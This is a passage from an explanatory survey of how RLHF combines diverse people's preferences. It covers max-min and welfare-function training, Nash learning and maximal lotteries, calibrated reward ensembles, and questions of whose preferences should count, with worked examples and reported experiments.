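A first experiment used GPT-2 to write film reviews, with 80 percent of the preference data favoring positive reviews and 20 percent favoring short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while max-min training produced positive, short ones. The two goals are compatible, so the majority gave up little.

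The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4 simulating the labelers. When the two groups of labelers were the same size, a single reward model correctly predicted 67 percent of one group's choices and 70 percent of the other's. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, accuracy was 72 percent for the majority and 42 percent for the minority, which is worse than random guessing. The clustering algorithm assigned every simulated labeler to the correct group after four rounds.

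GPT-4 then judged how often each group would prefer the trained model's answers to the starting model's. The table shows these win rates for three pairs of groups. Group B is the minority in the ten-to-one case.

| Training | Pair 1 (A / B) | Pair 2 (A / B) | Pair 3 (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| Pooled, equal groups | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
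| Pooled, ten to one | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

Pooled training on the ten-to-one data left the minority, group B, worse off than the starting model did. Max-min training gave group B a win rate 10 to 15 points higher than pooling did, without hurting group A. But Chakraborty and colleagues describe learning the group rewards from an even mix of users, so the second row is the fairer comparison, and there max-min raises group B's win rate by only 2 to 8 points. The test used 50 prompts, and if each counts once, a win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. The experiment is therefore good evidence that pooling can leave a minority worse off, but only weak evidence that max-min beats pooling when both groups are equally represented.

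### From nonlinear welfare to weighted sums

*MPO* (2025) reports that max-min training is unstable because competing rewards pull the policy in different directions, and that it takes a lot of compute because each reward needs its own model. Changing the welfare function also requires retraining the policy. Later methods try to avoid this by combining already trained policies.

They can do so because a max-min problem over policies always has the same solution as maximizing some weighted sum of rewards, though the right weights are hard to find. If Ann's reward has a weight of 1/3 and Ben's has 2/3, both answers in the earlier example score 2. The KL penalty then keeps the policy at the reference model's frequencies, and if the reference model gives both answers equally often, the result is the max-min policy.

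In *Projection Optimization*, Xiong and Singh (2025) represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are its expected rewards. The developer defines a target set of acceptable points, such as all points whose power mean is at least a chosen level. In each round, the method finds the nearest acceptable point and trains the policy on a weighted sum of rewards that moves it toward that point.

Suppose the target is an expected reward of at least 2 for both Ann and Ben, and there is no KL penalty. A policy that always gives A earns Ann 4 and Ben 1, or (4, 1). The nearest point that meets the target is (4, 2), which differs only in Ben's reward, so all the weight goes to Ben. Maximizing his reward gives a policy that always chooses B, with rewards (0, 3). The average of the two policies has expected rewards (2, 2), which meets the target.

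For a weighted sum of rewards, the best policy is a geometric pool of the policies trained on each reward, with matching weights, so each round requires almost no training once those policies exist. When several groups weigh the rewards differently, the same method can search for a policy acceptable to all of them or minimize a combined measure of how far the policy is from each group's target. Xiong and Singh prove that the result approaches the best achievable one with more rounds and enough data.

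They tested the method on Llama 2 7B with ready-made reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness and humor, using a power mean with p = 0.5. The score is the distance from the target set, so lower is better. The ranges below cover five weightings of the two rewards.

| Method | Harmless and helpful | Harmless and humorous |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | 0.02–0.23 | 0.22–0.72 |
| Averaging the trained models' parameters | 0.08–1.15 | 0.36–0.88 |
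| Combining the trained policies with fixed weights | 0.08–1.14 | 0.34–0.72 |
| Training on the power mean of each answer's rewards | 0.56–1.53 | 1.77–2.41 |

Projection did best in nine of the ten cases, although it barely beat fixed weights in several of them. The last method probably did badly in part because the researchers set negative rewards to zero, which gives training no signal for improving those answers.

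The score favors projection because it measures the quantity that projection minimizes, while the two fixed-weight methods optimize a weighted sum. The three rewards represent qualities of an answer rather than people. The experiment shows that developers can optimize a nonlinear welfare function with little compute, but it doesn't test whether doing so makes anyone better off.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) studies groups that keep their preference data separate. It proposes a rule that adjusts the groups' weights during training, based on how well the policy has served each group so far. The researchers trained Gemma 2B, another small model, on multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys. The adaptive rule had the highest fairness indices of the rules compared, and its scores for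 the worst-served group were competitive. The researchers caution that the surveys may make agreement between groups relatively easy. The test also doesn't cover free text, where answers differ in many more ways.

Developers can also use a welfare function before training, to decide whose preferences to collect. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) predicts how much additional labels would improve the data for each of several personas, and uses a welfare function to divide the labeling budget among them. This could help when small groups' rewards are hard to estimate. The guarantee applies only to finding the best division of the budget according to those predictions, so the policy could still perform poorly if the predictions are wrong.

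### Experiments with real people

The best evidence about how real people respond comes from an earlier study, *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022). More than 3,000 people in the UK discussed political questions, such as whether to lower speed limits, in groups of four or five. Each person wrote a short opinion, and a version of DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model, Chinchilla, wrote statements intended to win the whole group's agreement.

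A reward model then predicted how much each person would agree with each statement. It used the person's written opinion in place of a personal vector, so it could make predictions for people who had never compared any statements. The team combined the predictions for a group with a welfare function and picked the highest-scoring of 16 statements. The participants rated the chosen statements from 1 to 7. The team used the welfare function only to select statements and didn't train the language model to maximize it.

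When the system used the utilitarian function, participants preferred its statements more than 70 percent of the time over those from a model that was only prompted. They also preferred its best statement to the best opinion written by another member of their group 65 percent of the time. The statements depended on whose opinions the system received. When the researchers left out someone's opinion without telling them, that person's agreement was about half a point lower than that of the people included, while quality ratings hardly differed. Participants also agreed slightly more with statements selected for predicted utilitarian welfare than with unselected ones from the same model.

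The choice of welfare function made no reliable difference. Bakker and colleagues selected statements for the same groups using the sum (utilitarian), the Nash product and the minimum (max-min), then calculated all three kinds of welfare from people's actual ratings. No function reliably did best on its own measure. In the only difference distinguishable from chance, the utilitarian choice raised the lowest rating more than the max-min choice did, the opposite of what would be expected.

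They suggest that the utilitarian statements already helped the most dissatisfied members, so the three functions tended to select similar statements. All the candidates came from a model trained to find consensus, so they probably differed little. Errors in the reward model may also have hurt the max-min function, which is more sensitive to them than the sum. The null result therefore shows only that changing the welfare function need not change what people experience, even when the functions can rank statements differently in theory.

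Later experiments provide little evidence on this. Park and colleagues used real people's ratings in their summarization test, but they combined qualities of a summary rather than different people's rewards, and they published sample outputs with no quantitative comparison. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) trained models on participants' ratings of qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. It used five versions of the data that resolved disagreements differently, so it tested ways of merging labels rather than combining individual rewards.

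A direct test would be to train several policies on the same people's rewards, changing only the welfare function, and then have those people rate the policies' answers to questions that divide them. The possible answers would have to differ enough that different welfare functions select different answers. The consensus statements probably did not differ that much.

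## Whether one reward model is the right target

A pooled fit, an explicit welfare function and a fit that respects the axioms all produce one score per answer, on the premise that developers should compress a group's preferences this way. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues trace this premise to the assumption, discussed earlier, that labelers share one standard. They note that training on one score has worked well on tasks where labelers largely agree.

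When labelers disagree, the reward model's score doesn't show majority cycles or polarized opinions, and policy training can't restore that information. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how training then magnifies small differences. If 51 percent of people prefer one of two answers, RLHF without a KL penalty always gives that answer, but if that share falls to 49 percent, it always gives the other.

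*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) mentions a more basic objection from some philosophers, who think that certain values are incommensurable, meaning that one can't be traded for another at any rate. On that view, any formula that weighs honesty against kindness is mistaken, whatever its weights. But a chatbot still has to answer, and the objection doesn't tell developers how it should do so.

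### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues call a system pluralistic if it can represent diverse human values and perspectives. They define three ways to do this. The first is named after the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable.

| Form | What the model does | When someone asks whether to quit a job and write a novel |
|---|---|---|
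| Overton | Presents every reasonable answer, as a list or a synthesis | Explains the case for quitting and the case for staying |
| Steerable | Faithfully follows a viewpoint that someone specifies | Advises caution if the user asks for a cautious adviser |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population would | Encourages 55 percent of users if 55 percent of people would |

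A single reward model can support Overton pluralism, because one answer can set out several views and labelers can prefer that answer. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) relays the argument that ordinary training already encourages such answers, since longer answers usually mention several perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model specifically to give them. However, Sorensen and colleagues point out that people tend to prefer assertive answers, which could teach a reward model to favor answers that present only one view. Someone must also decide which answers are reasonable, and too wide a range creates a false balance between strong and weak positions.

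A single reward model can also serve steerable pluralism if the prompt includes the requested viewpoint. The same answer y can then get a high reward r(x, y) when the prompt x asks for a cautious adviser and a low one when it asks for a bold adviser. Labelers who disagree about whether someone should quit a job may still agree on which answer is more cautious, so specifying a viewpoint can remove much of the disagreement.

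Distributional pluralism fits much less well. If developers know how often the policy should give each answer, they can set the reward to

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where p is the target distribution. Substituting this into the formula for the optimal policy gives exactly p. But this reward depends on β and the reference model, so it no longer measures how much people value an answer. Pairwise comparisons also don't generally reveal p.

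Sorensen and colleagues found that alignment training usually moves models away from human response distributions. They measured the distance between models' and people's answers to multiple-choice surveys, where zero means the two distributions match. For US respondents, the distance rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for Llama 2 13B and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B. The only exception was GPT-3 on a personality questionnaire. Some of the trained models, such as Alpaca, had learned by imitation without RLHF, so reward models can't fully explain the shift.

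A model can match a population's overall preferences without representing its members. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) describes two equally large groups, one choosing an option 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still matches the overall 50–50 split.

### Four alternatives on one example

In the earlier example about the novel, 55 percent of labelers ranked the answers A, B, C, and 45 percent ranked them B, C, A. The table compares the policy from a pooled fit with four alternatives and omits the KL penalty for the alternatives.

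| Method | Gives A | Gives B | Gives C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fit with β = 0.2 | 7% | 93% | 0% |
| Nash learning | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Calibrated ensemble, sampled by weight | 55% | 45% | 0% |
| Population-proportional alignment | 55% | 45% | 0% |
| Policy designed to offer two answers | 53% | 47% | 0% |

### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a preference model. It takes two answers and predicts what share of people prefer the first. Let P(π ≻ π′) be the chance that a random person prefers an answer from policy π to one from policy π′. Nash learning looks for

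$$\pi^{*}\in\arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\;P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

This policy wins at least half the time against any opponent. If no policy could guarantee that, the minimax theorem of game theory implies that some opponent would beat every policy more than half the time. That opponent would then beat itself more than half the time, which is impossible.

During training, the policy writes one answer and an opponent writes another. In one version of the algorithm, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the starting model. The reward is the preference model's prediction.

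*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that the solution is a maximal lottery, a randomized voting rule from the 1960s. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it. In a three-way cycle, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin of victory between the other two. Take the earlier cycle in which 64 percent prefer a to b, 64 percent prefer b to c, and 55 percent prefer c to a:

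| Contest | Margin in points | Answer not in the contest | Its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a beats b | 28 | c | 42% |
| b beats c | 28 | a | 42% |
| c beats a | 10 | b | 15% |

Against an opponent that always gives *a*, the lottery loses by 28 points when it draws *b* and wins by 10 when it draws *c*. Since it draws *c* 2.8 times as often as *b*, the gains and losses cancel. They also cancel against an opponent that always gives *b* or always gives *c*, so no opponent can win on average. A pooled fit ranks *a* first, and a policy trained on it without a KL penalty would always give *a*, although 55 percent of people prefer *c* to *a*.

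Under the lottery, an option's probability can fall when its support grows. If the share preferring c to a rises from 55 to 60 percent, c's probability falls from 42 to 37 percent, while b's rises from 15 to 26 percent. Kim and colleagues list this failure of monotonicity among the rule's drawbacks.

Nash learning fixes a serious fault of the pooled fit. An ideal preference model predicts each pair separately, so the choice between A and B no longer depends on how often the language model wrote C. Exact copies of an answer don't affect the result either, though Halpern and colleagues note in their survey that near-copies still can. The method also has the best possible distortion guarantee for anonymous comparisons, as described earlier.

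Nash learning mixes answers only when majorities cycle or tie, so it is less pluralistic than it may seem. When there is a Condorcet winner, as in the novel example, it never gives B, the answer that 45 percent prefer. Its choice also flips when support for an answer falls from 51 to 49 percent, as RLHF's does.

### Several rewards that match the split

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping several weighted reward models instead of one. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the models that rank one answer above the other equals the share of people who prefer it. In the novel example, the only solution gives weight 0.55 to a model that ranks the answers A, B, C and weight 0.45 to one that ranks them B, C, A.

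Developers don't need to know who made each comparison, but they need several labels per pair. They can then train a policy on each reward and use the policies for any of the three forms of pluralism. They can show answers from every policy, use the one that best fits a user's stated viewpoint, or pick one at random according to the weights.

A small set of rewards is enough for approximate calibration. Suppose developers could draw k people at random and use their rewards. If a share p of the population prefers an answer, the share of the k people who prefer it has a variance of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Some set of k rewards must do at least as well as the average draw, so 25 rewards can keep the average squared error within 0.01, or a typical error of 10 percentage points. In practice, the researchers train the rewards one at a time, each on the error that remains.

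They tested this with Llama 3 8B on four data sets. Two to four rewards predicted the splits among labelers better than any single reward could, and improvement leveled off at about six. But the comparison assumes that a single reward predicts a unanimous vote for the answer it scores higher. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model predicts a probability and could match a 60–40 split directly, so the result doesn't show that several rewards predict people's choices better than one. Several rewards have an advantage in policy training, because a policy trained on one reward tends to concentrate on a few answers, while a mixture of policies keeps the split.

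The rewards also may not match real groups, because different crowds can produce the same pairwise splits. In the earlier example of two crowds whose pairs all split 50–50, either crowd's set of rewards is perfectly calibrated for both. But sampling from one set never gives B, while sampling from the other gives B half the time.

A calibrated set could include extreme rewards that most people would reject. Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can remove outliers with a limited loss of calibration, but their definition of an outlier is loose when people disagree a lot. For any multiple m of at least 2, a reward counts as an outlier only if its rate of disagreement with people is more than m times that of the best single reward, plus a margin. In one of their data sets, even the best possible reward would disagree with labelers on 37 percent of comparisons. For m above 2.7, the threshold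 there exceeds 100 percent, so no reward could count as an outlier.

### Influence in proportion to numbers

Kim and colleagues want each answer's probability to reflect the share of people who rank it first. Pairwise choices don't reveal that share, but they do limit it. Everyone who ranks an answer first also prefers it to each rival, so the share can't exceed the answer's worst result in any pairwise contest. Call this limit u. The policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its limit:

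$$\pi(y)=\frac{u(y)}{\sum_{z}u(z)},\qquad u(y)=\min_{z\neq y}P(y\succ z)$$

In the novel example, the limits are 0.55 for A, 0.45 for B and 0 for C, because everyone prefers B to C. They add up to 1, so the policy matches the true first-place shares exactly. In the cycle above, the limits are 0.45, 0.36 and 0.36, which add up to 1.17. Each answer therefore gets at least 1/1.17, or 85 percent, of its first-place share.

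The guarantee weakens as the number of closely matched answers grows. With ten answers and a 50–50 split on every pair, any answer could be the favorite of half the people and the least favorite of the rest. Some answer must get a probability of 10 percent or less, so no method that uses only pairwise data can guarantee every answer a probability of more than a fifth of its first-place share.

Near-copies of an answer also distort the result. Suppose answer A has two wordings and people are evenly split between them. Each wording then has a limit of 0.5, and their combined probability is 69 percent instead of 55 percent.

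The method limits what a group can gain by misreporting. If 20 percent of people share a favorite, misreporting can't raise its probability above 60 percent. But a method that gives groups proportional influence can't always choose a Condorcet winner, so Kim and colleagues add a parameter that moves the policy gradually from one aim to the other.

In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the proportional policy's choice beat a randomly chosen film 60 percent of the time, compared with about 78 percent for RLHF and 77 percent for Nash learning. But the proportional policy chose every film at least 49 percent as often as people ranked it first, while the other two methods never chose some people's favorites. In tests with a small language model and preferences simulated by GPT-4.1, the differences from Direct Preference Optimization were smaller. The same minimum rose from 38 percent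 with Direct Preference Optimization to 50 percent with the proportional policy for disagreements about style, and only from 13 to 14 percent for disagreements about the level of expertise.

### Letting the user choose from several answers

A chatbot can also offer k answers and let the user choose. Cai and Zheng prove that for any mixture of Plackett-Luce preferences, there is a policy whose answers win at least k/(k + 1) of the time when users choose among k independent answers from it and one from any rival policy. The guarantee is 80 percent with four answers and 90 percent with nine.

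The proof uses a game with k + 1 players. Each player chooses a policy and submits one answer from it, and a random user picks a favorite. If all players use the same policy, each wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time. The game has an equilibrium in which all players use the same policy, so a player who switches to another policy still wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time. The other k players together therefore win at least k/(k + 1) of the time. With k = 1, this is Nash learning. The bound can't be improved in general.

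Sampling a Nash policy repeatedly may not help. In the novel example, it always gives A, so the 45 percent of people who prefer B never see it, however many samples are drawn. The equilibrium policy for two answers gives A 53 percent of the time and B 47 percent. With two samples from this policy, about 75 percent of people see their favorite, compared with 55 percent under the Nash policy.

Under the Plackett-Luce model, the guarantee makes the benefit look larger than it is because of the duplicate problem described earlier. Even k identical answers would win k/(k + 1) of the time against an equally good one. Cai and Zheng also prove the guarantee for people with fixed rankings, who gain nothing from a second copy. That version is more convincing, although it counts ties as wins for the k answers.

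The method has other limits. A policy designed for four answers guarantees a win rate of only 20 percent if the user sees one, while Nash learning guarantees 50 percent. Users may not want to read several answers, and an automated selector can choose badly for them. Cai and Zheng haven't yet tested the method on language models.

### The case for keeping one reward

One argument for a single reward is that it takes fewer resources. Eight rewards with a policy for each require training and storing eight times as many models, and showing users four answers takes about four times as much computation. This argument doesn't apply to every alternative, because Kim and colleagues' method takes about as many resources as RLHF.

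A chatbot that samples from different viewpoints may also give two people different advice on the same medical question by chance. Sorensen and colleagues agree that such randomness is undesirable where developers need tight control over a model's behavior, such as in customer support.

A model that reproduces people's views in proportion also reproduces harmful ones. If 5 percent of labelers prefer an answer that recommends beating a dog, a distributional policy would give that advice to one user in twenty. Such a policy needs limits, and so does a steerable model, since a user could ask it for the viewpoint of someone who hates a minority. Developers can set these limits for everyone with a single reward or a list of rules. Sorensen and colleagues want models to be adaptable within an acceptable range. Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested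 topics. They also warn that too many refusals make a chatbot less useful and that a seemingly neutral answer can still frame an issue in a biased way.

Letting users choose also assumes that an answer affects only the person who reads it. When an owner asks how to discipline a pet, the answer also affects the pet. If someone asks for four versions of a false rumor and picks the most convincing one, the choice satisfies that user but harms other people, and it would still count as a success in Cai and Zheng's win rate.

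Sometimes a group can have only one outcome. Wu and Bodhwani acknowledge that aggregation is useful when a system must choose an action. An AI agent that books a restaurant for ten friends has to pick one, so keeping a separate reward for each friend only postpones the decision.

These are good reasons to make some decisions once for everyone, but they don't show that fitting one reward model to pooled preferences is a good way to make them. Developers could use shared rules to exclude answers that harm other people, use an explicit welfare function for actions that affect a group, and let users choose among the remaining answers when the choice affects only them.

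### Risks of personalization

Steerable models and lists of answers can lead to personalization, in which a chatbot adapts to each user. Halpern and colleagues warn in their survey that this can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* raises the same concerns, along with polarization, and gives them as a reason to keep the number of rewards small. Neither paper measures these effects.

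Personalization can also misrepresent the people it is meant to serve. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels can hide differences within a group. Halpern and colleagues cite evidence that models told to adopt a particular viewpoint often give inconsistent or stereotyped answers.

Wu and Bodhwani add that predicting each user's preferences well doesn't show that a system represents disagreement in the population. A chatbot could please every user while hiding from each of them that others disagree. Overton answers avoid this because everyone sees the same range of views. They therefore seem a better default than personalization for contested public questions.

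## Whose welfare counts

Before applying a social welfare function, developers have to decide whose rewards it combines, how much weight each person gets, and whether people's stated preferences are a good measure of how well off they are. They face these decisions even without a single reward, because a policy that gives answers in proportion to people's views also needs a population to match. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works on pluralistic alignment and related topics, and only 29 specified both a form of pluralism and a real group of people to compare the model with.

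Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers can't avoid ethical choices by building an AI that follows society's views. They must still decide on standing (whose values count), measurement (how to find out what those values are) and aggregation (how to combine them). Society has many aggregate views, and these three decisions determine which one the AI follows. Designers can't leave the decisions to the social choice process itself, because someone must first decide who takes part. Women in the United States, for example, first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, cites Baum's analysis and agrees that social choice seems unable to settle these questions.

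### The weights that training already assigns

A pooled fit gives every comparison the same weight, so a person's influence is proportional to the number of comparisons they make. If labeler i makes n_i comparisons of two answers and chooses the first with probability P_i, the share that the reward model tries to match is

$$P \;=\; \frac{\sum_i n_i\,P_i}{\sum_i n_i}$$

Suppose five full-time labelers make 1,000 comparisons each and 1,000 volunteers make five each. Both groups supply 5,000 comparisons and have the same total influence, so each full-time labeler has 200 times the influence of a volunteer.

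If the full-time labelers choose answer A 80 percent of the time and the volunteers choose it 30 percent of the time, the pooled share for A is 55 percent. With equal weight per person, it would be 30 percent. Under the usual KL penalty with β = 0.2, and a reference model that gives both answers equally often, the trained policy gives A 73 percent of the time with pooled data and 1.5 percent of the time with equal weight per person.

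Developers can equalize people's influence by dividing each comparison's weight by the number of comparisons its labeler made. This makes the estimate noisier. In the example, it would be about as precise as a fit to 5,050 equally weighted comparisons, although the developer paid for 10,000.

When all labelers have equal weight, a group's influence depends on how many of its members were recruited, rather than on its share of the population. Survey researchers correct for this by giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups. But reweighting can't represent a group that has no labelers, and if a group has very few, the estimate of its preferences is unreliable.

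### Who the labelers are

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, tried to recruit more widely than earlier projects. They used the crowdwork platform Prolific to find 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who talked with 21 language models and rated the answers. The samples from the United Kingdom and the United States, about 300 people each, roughly matched the census in age, gender and ethnicity. These two countries supplied about 40 percent of the participants but have about 5 percent of the world's population. All the participants spoke English, and they were disproportionately White, Western and educated.

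Volunteers aren't necessarily more representative. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* describes a collection that more than 13,000 volunteers put together in 35 languages, but about 80 percent of it is in English, German and Spanish.

The choice of annotators can affect which model ranks highest. In PRISM, one model ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than in the full sample, and another ranked seven places higher among those from Africa. This is partly because people talk about different things. For example, Americans asked about abortion more often than participants in any other region. But people still disagreed when they asked the same question, such as whether God exists.

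Kirk and colleagues then tested how much the choice of labelers affects everyone else. They drew a small group from the British or American sample, picked the model that group rated highest on average, and measured how well the rest of the population liked it. Groups of 10 chose poorly more often than groups of 100. In the American sample, groups made up only of men chose models that suited the whole population less well than those chosen by mixed groups. Groups of 100 White people chose models that suited the population slightly better on average than those chosen by representative groups, but suited people who weren't White less well. Even the most popular model was the favorite only 45 percent of the time when it appeared beside three others.

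Demographic groups sometimes have similar preferences. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 people judged which of two actions was better in various situations. Their tendency to favor actions that show a given trait was similar across nationalities, ages and genders. PRISM asked for controversial topics, so it should show more disagreement. Groups with similar average tendencies can also make opposite choices in individual situations.

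*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) had seven open reward models score possible replies to survey questions, converted the scores into probabilities, and compared these with the replies of 60 groups of Americans. The models differed in how well they matched people overall, but they tended to match the same groups best (rank correlation 0.67). The best match was with people from the American South with less formal education, which is surprising if we expect reward models to reflect a liberal, educated elite.

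Converting scores into probabilities may explain part of this result. If a reward model gives all replies similar scores, their probabilities are nearly equal, and the model looks closest to whichever group is most divided. The study shows that reward models match some groups' replies better than others', but it doesn't show that the labelers' backgrounds caused the pattern.

Two years after PRISM, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 participants for *PRISM-X* to compare four chatbots without knowing which was which. One had been trained on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings, and another had also learned from each participant's own ratings. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the pooled chatbot 4.3 points above the original model and the personalized one 5.8 points above it, so pooling gave about three quarters of the benefit of personalization. This suggests that whose ratings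 count affects average satisfaction less than the differences between people might imply. But much of the pooled chatbot's advantage came from its longer answers, and the returning participants may not be typical of all 1,500 people in PRISM.

### Choosing whose preferences to measure

Human labels are expensive, so developers often let a language model predict people's choices. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* warns that this takes decisions away from the people who supply data and gives them to the model and whoever writes its prompt. The predictions can also be inaccurate for individuals. In PRISM-X, GPT-4o was given each participant's profile and conversations, and it correctly picked that person's favorite of four chatbots 40 percent of the time. The chatbot that participants rated highest was also the one they ranked first 69 percent of the time.

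*Who Should We Listen to More?* asks which people's predicted labels a developer should replace with real ones. It measures how well the data represent a person by one minus the average squared error of that person's labels. A real label counts as having no error. A social welfare function then combines these scores, and the method repeatedly buys the label that raises welfare most. For person i, the gain from one more label is roughly

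$$\Delta_i \;\approx\; \frac{s}{M}\;\,w_i\,\big(U_i+\varepsilon\big)^{\rho-1}$$

Here, s is the expected squared error that the label removes, M is the number of comparisons per person, and U_i is the person's current score. The constant ε is 0.5 in the experiments. Developers choose the weight w_i and the parameter ρ. The weight lets them favor a group that is especially important to an application, and ρ works like the power in a power mean.

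At ρ = 1, a person's priority depends only on their weight and the error. At ρ = −5, someone with a score of 0.77 gets 1.8 times the priority of someone with a score of 0.90, which is almost the same as doubling the lower-scoring person's weight. If ρ is negative enough, the method maximizes the lowest score and the weights no longer matter.

The main tests used invented personas with artificial preferences. A random tenth of the personas formed the priority group, and the developer could buy labels for 20 percent of the comparisons. The table shows the scores for one of the data sets, in percent:

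| Labels | Average | Worst-represented tenth | Priority group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted only | 81.8 | 77.6 | 81.7 |
| Random purchases | 85.5 | 82.3 | 85.2 |
| Equal weights, ρ = 1 | 90.2 | 87.8 | 90.5 |
| Double weight for the priority group, ρ = −5 | 90.0 | 87.2 | 94.2 |

Doubling the priority group's weight while keeping ρ at 1 had a much larger effect. It raised the group's score by 9 to 10 points and directed more than a third of the budget to a tenth of the personas. A small change in weights can have this effect because many possible comparisons are almost equally useful, so doubling a group's weight moves most of its comparisons ahead of everyone else's.

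The trained policies differed far less. Changing the weights and ρ moved each measure by at most 0.13 percentage points in the two data sets where the researchers tested this. Choosing the most informative labels helped much more than choosing which people to favor. Buying labels by this method recovered 75 to 86 percent of the average improvement that a full set of real labels would have given.

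The method also leaves the main conflict between people unresolved. Its policies receive a profile of the person they are answering, so better data for one persona needn't make the answers worse for another. Developers who train one reward model for everybody would still have to decide how to combine the preferences they had measured.

### Candidates for standing

Baum points out that people give two reasons for consulting a crowd. One is that everybody should have a say in decisions that affect them. The other is that crowds reach better conclusions than individuals, a claim that requires some independent standard of what is better.

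The case for relying on paid labelers is that companies can train them and check their work, whereas *Users as Annotators* (2025) describes the lack of quality control as a critical limitation of feedback from users. This is a good argument for questions that have a correct answer, but it gives labelers no special claim to decide contested values. For example, the roughly 40 contractors who worked on InstructGPT had no more right than anyone else to decide what a chatbot says about disciplining pets.

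**Users** are affected by the answers they get, and they know what they were trying to do when they asked. They could also supply far more data than any company could buy. However, their choices can harm people who never use the system. Baum gives the example of self-driving cars that learn from their passengers, who may prefer to travel fast even though this exposes everyone else to more pollution. Frequent users would also dominate the data. By 2025, 32 percent of the PRISM-X participants used language models daily. If every day of use produced one rating, a daily user would have about 30 times the influence of a monthly one.

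One advantage of giving standing to the **citizens of a jurisdiction** is that it already has rules about who may vote and ways to hold officials accountable. But a chatbot also affects people outside the jurisdiction, and the voting rules exclude children. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15, and young people's views differ from adults' on some issues. Baum thinks excluding children may not matter much if their parents have standing.

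The right to a say in decisions most directly supports counting **everyone affected**. Conitzer and colleagues start from this group and suggest that developers consult a representative sample (as in citizens' assemblies), let the group elect representatives, or let people delegate their say to others. But we can't identify who will be affected until we know how the system will behave, which depends on whose preferences it follows.

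Animals and future people may have the most at stake, but they can't provide preference labels. Baum imagines robots that run factory farms and learn their values only from humans. These robots could continue the abuse of livestock, or make it worse by replacing workers who had some sympathy for the animals. Future generations could suffer similarly, since people usually give less weight to events after their own lifetimes.

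Someone would have to speak for animals, small children and future people. Conitzer and colleagues suggest dedicated representatives for the first two groups. But if every future person counted equally, future people would vastly outvote the living, and whoever chose their representatives would control the result. Baum raises a related problem about AI systems that might deserve standing, because anyone could make many copies of them.

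Developers can also adopt a fixed rule, such as a ban on advice that causes animals needless suffering, to protect those who can't provide labels. The system then no longer merely follows people's preferences. But a rule seems more honest than asking a proxy to guess how a cow would rank two answers, and it doesn't require deciding how much weight cows should get relative to people.

### Preferences that may not deserve weight

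John Harsanyi, whose theorem supports adding utilities, wanted the sum to exclude preferences that come from sadism, envy or malice. The political philosopher Robert Goodin called this kind of filtering "laundering preferences".

Baum considers excluding antisocial people altogether, as some democracies do with convicted criminals. The main objection is that someone has to define who is antisocial, and past definitions of madness now look badly mistaken. Harsanyi's proposal is less drastic because it excludes only a person's malicious preferences and still counts the rest of their interests. However, someone still has to judge which preferences are malicious.

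The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to counting preferences about how other people live. Suppose 40 people want a chatbot's advice on same-sex relationships, and 60 others would never ask for it but want the chatbot to refuse those who do. A single reward model fit to all 100 people's preferences favors refusal, 60 to 40. If we count only what people want for themselves, nobody opposes giving the advice.

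We can't discard all preferences about the answers other people receive, though. Someone who doesn't want a chatbot to recommend beating dogs, or to write false rumors about a neighbor, has such a preference, but these answers harm someone, while relationship advice to a stranger doesn't. We can't use comparison data to tell these cases apart because the data record what a labeler chose but not why.

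Preferences can also be misinformed. If a labeler prefers a wrong answer because it sounds confident, correcting the mistake respects what that person wanted. Harsanyi went further and proposed counting the preferences people would have if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. Some proposals for advanced AI similarly ask a system to work out what humanity would want after long reflection.

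Baum doubts that reflection reliably improves people's values. For example, the philosopher David Benatar concluded after careful reasoning that having children is wrong, so humanity should die out. Few people would consider that an improvement on common sense. Designers would also have to choose between private reflection and group discussion, which can lead to different conclusions.

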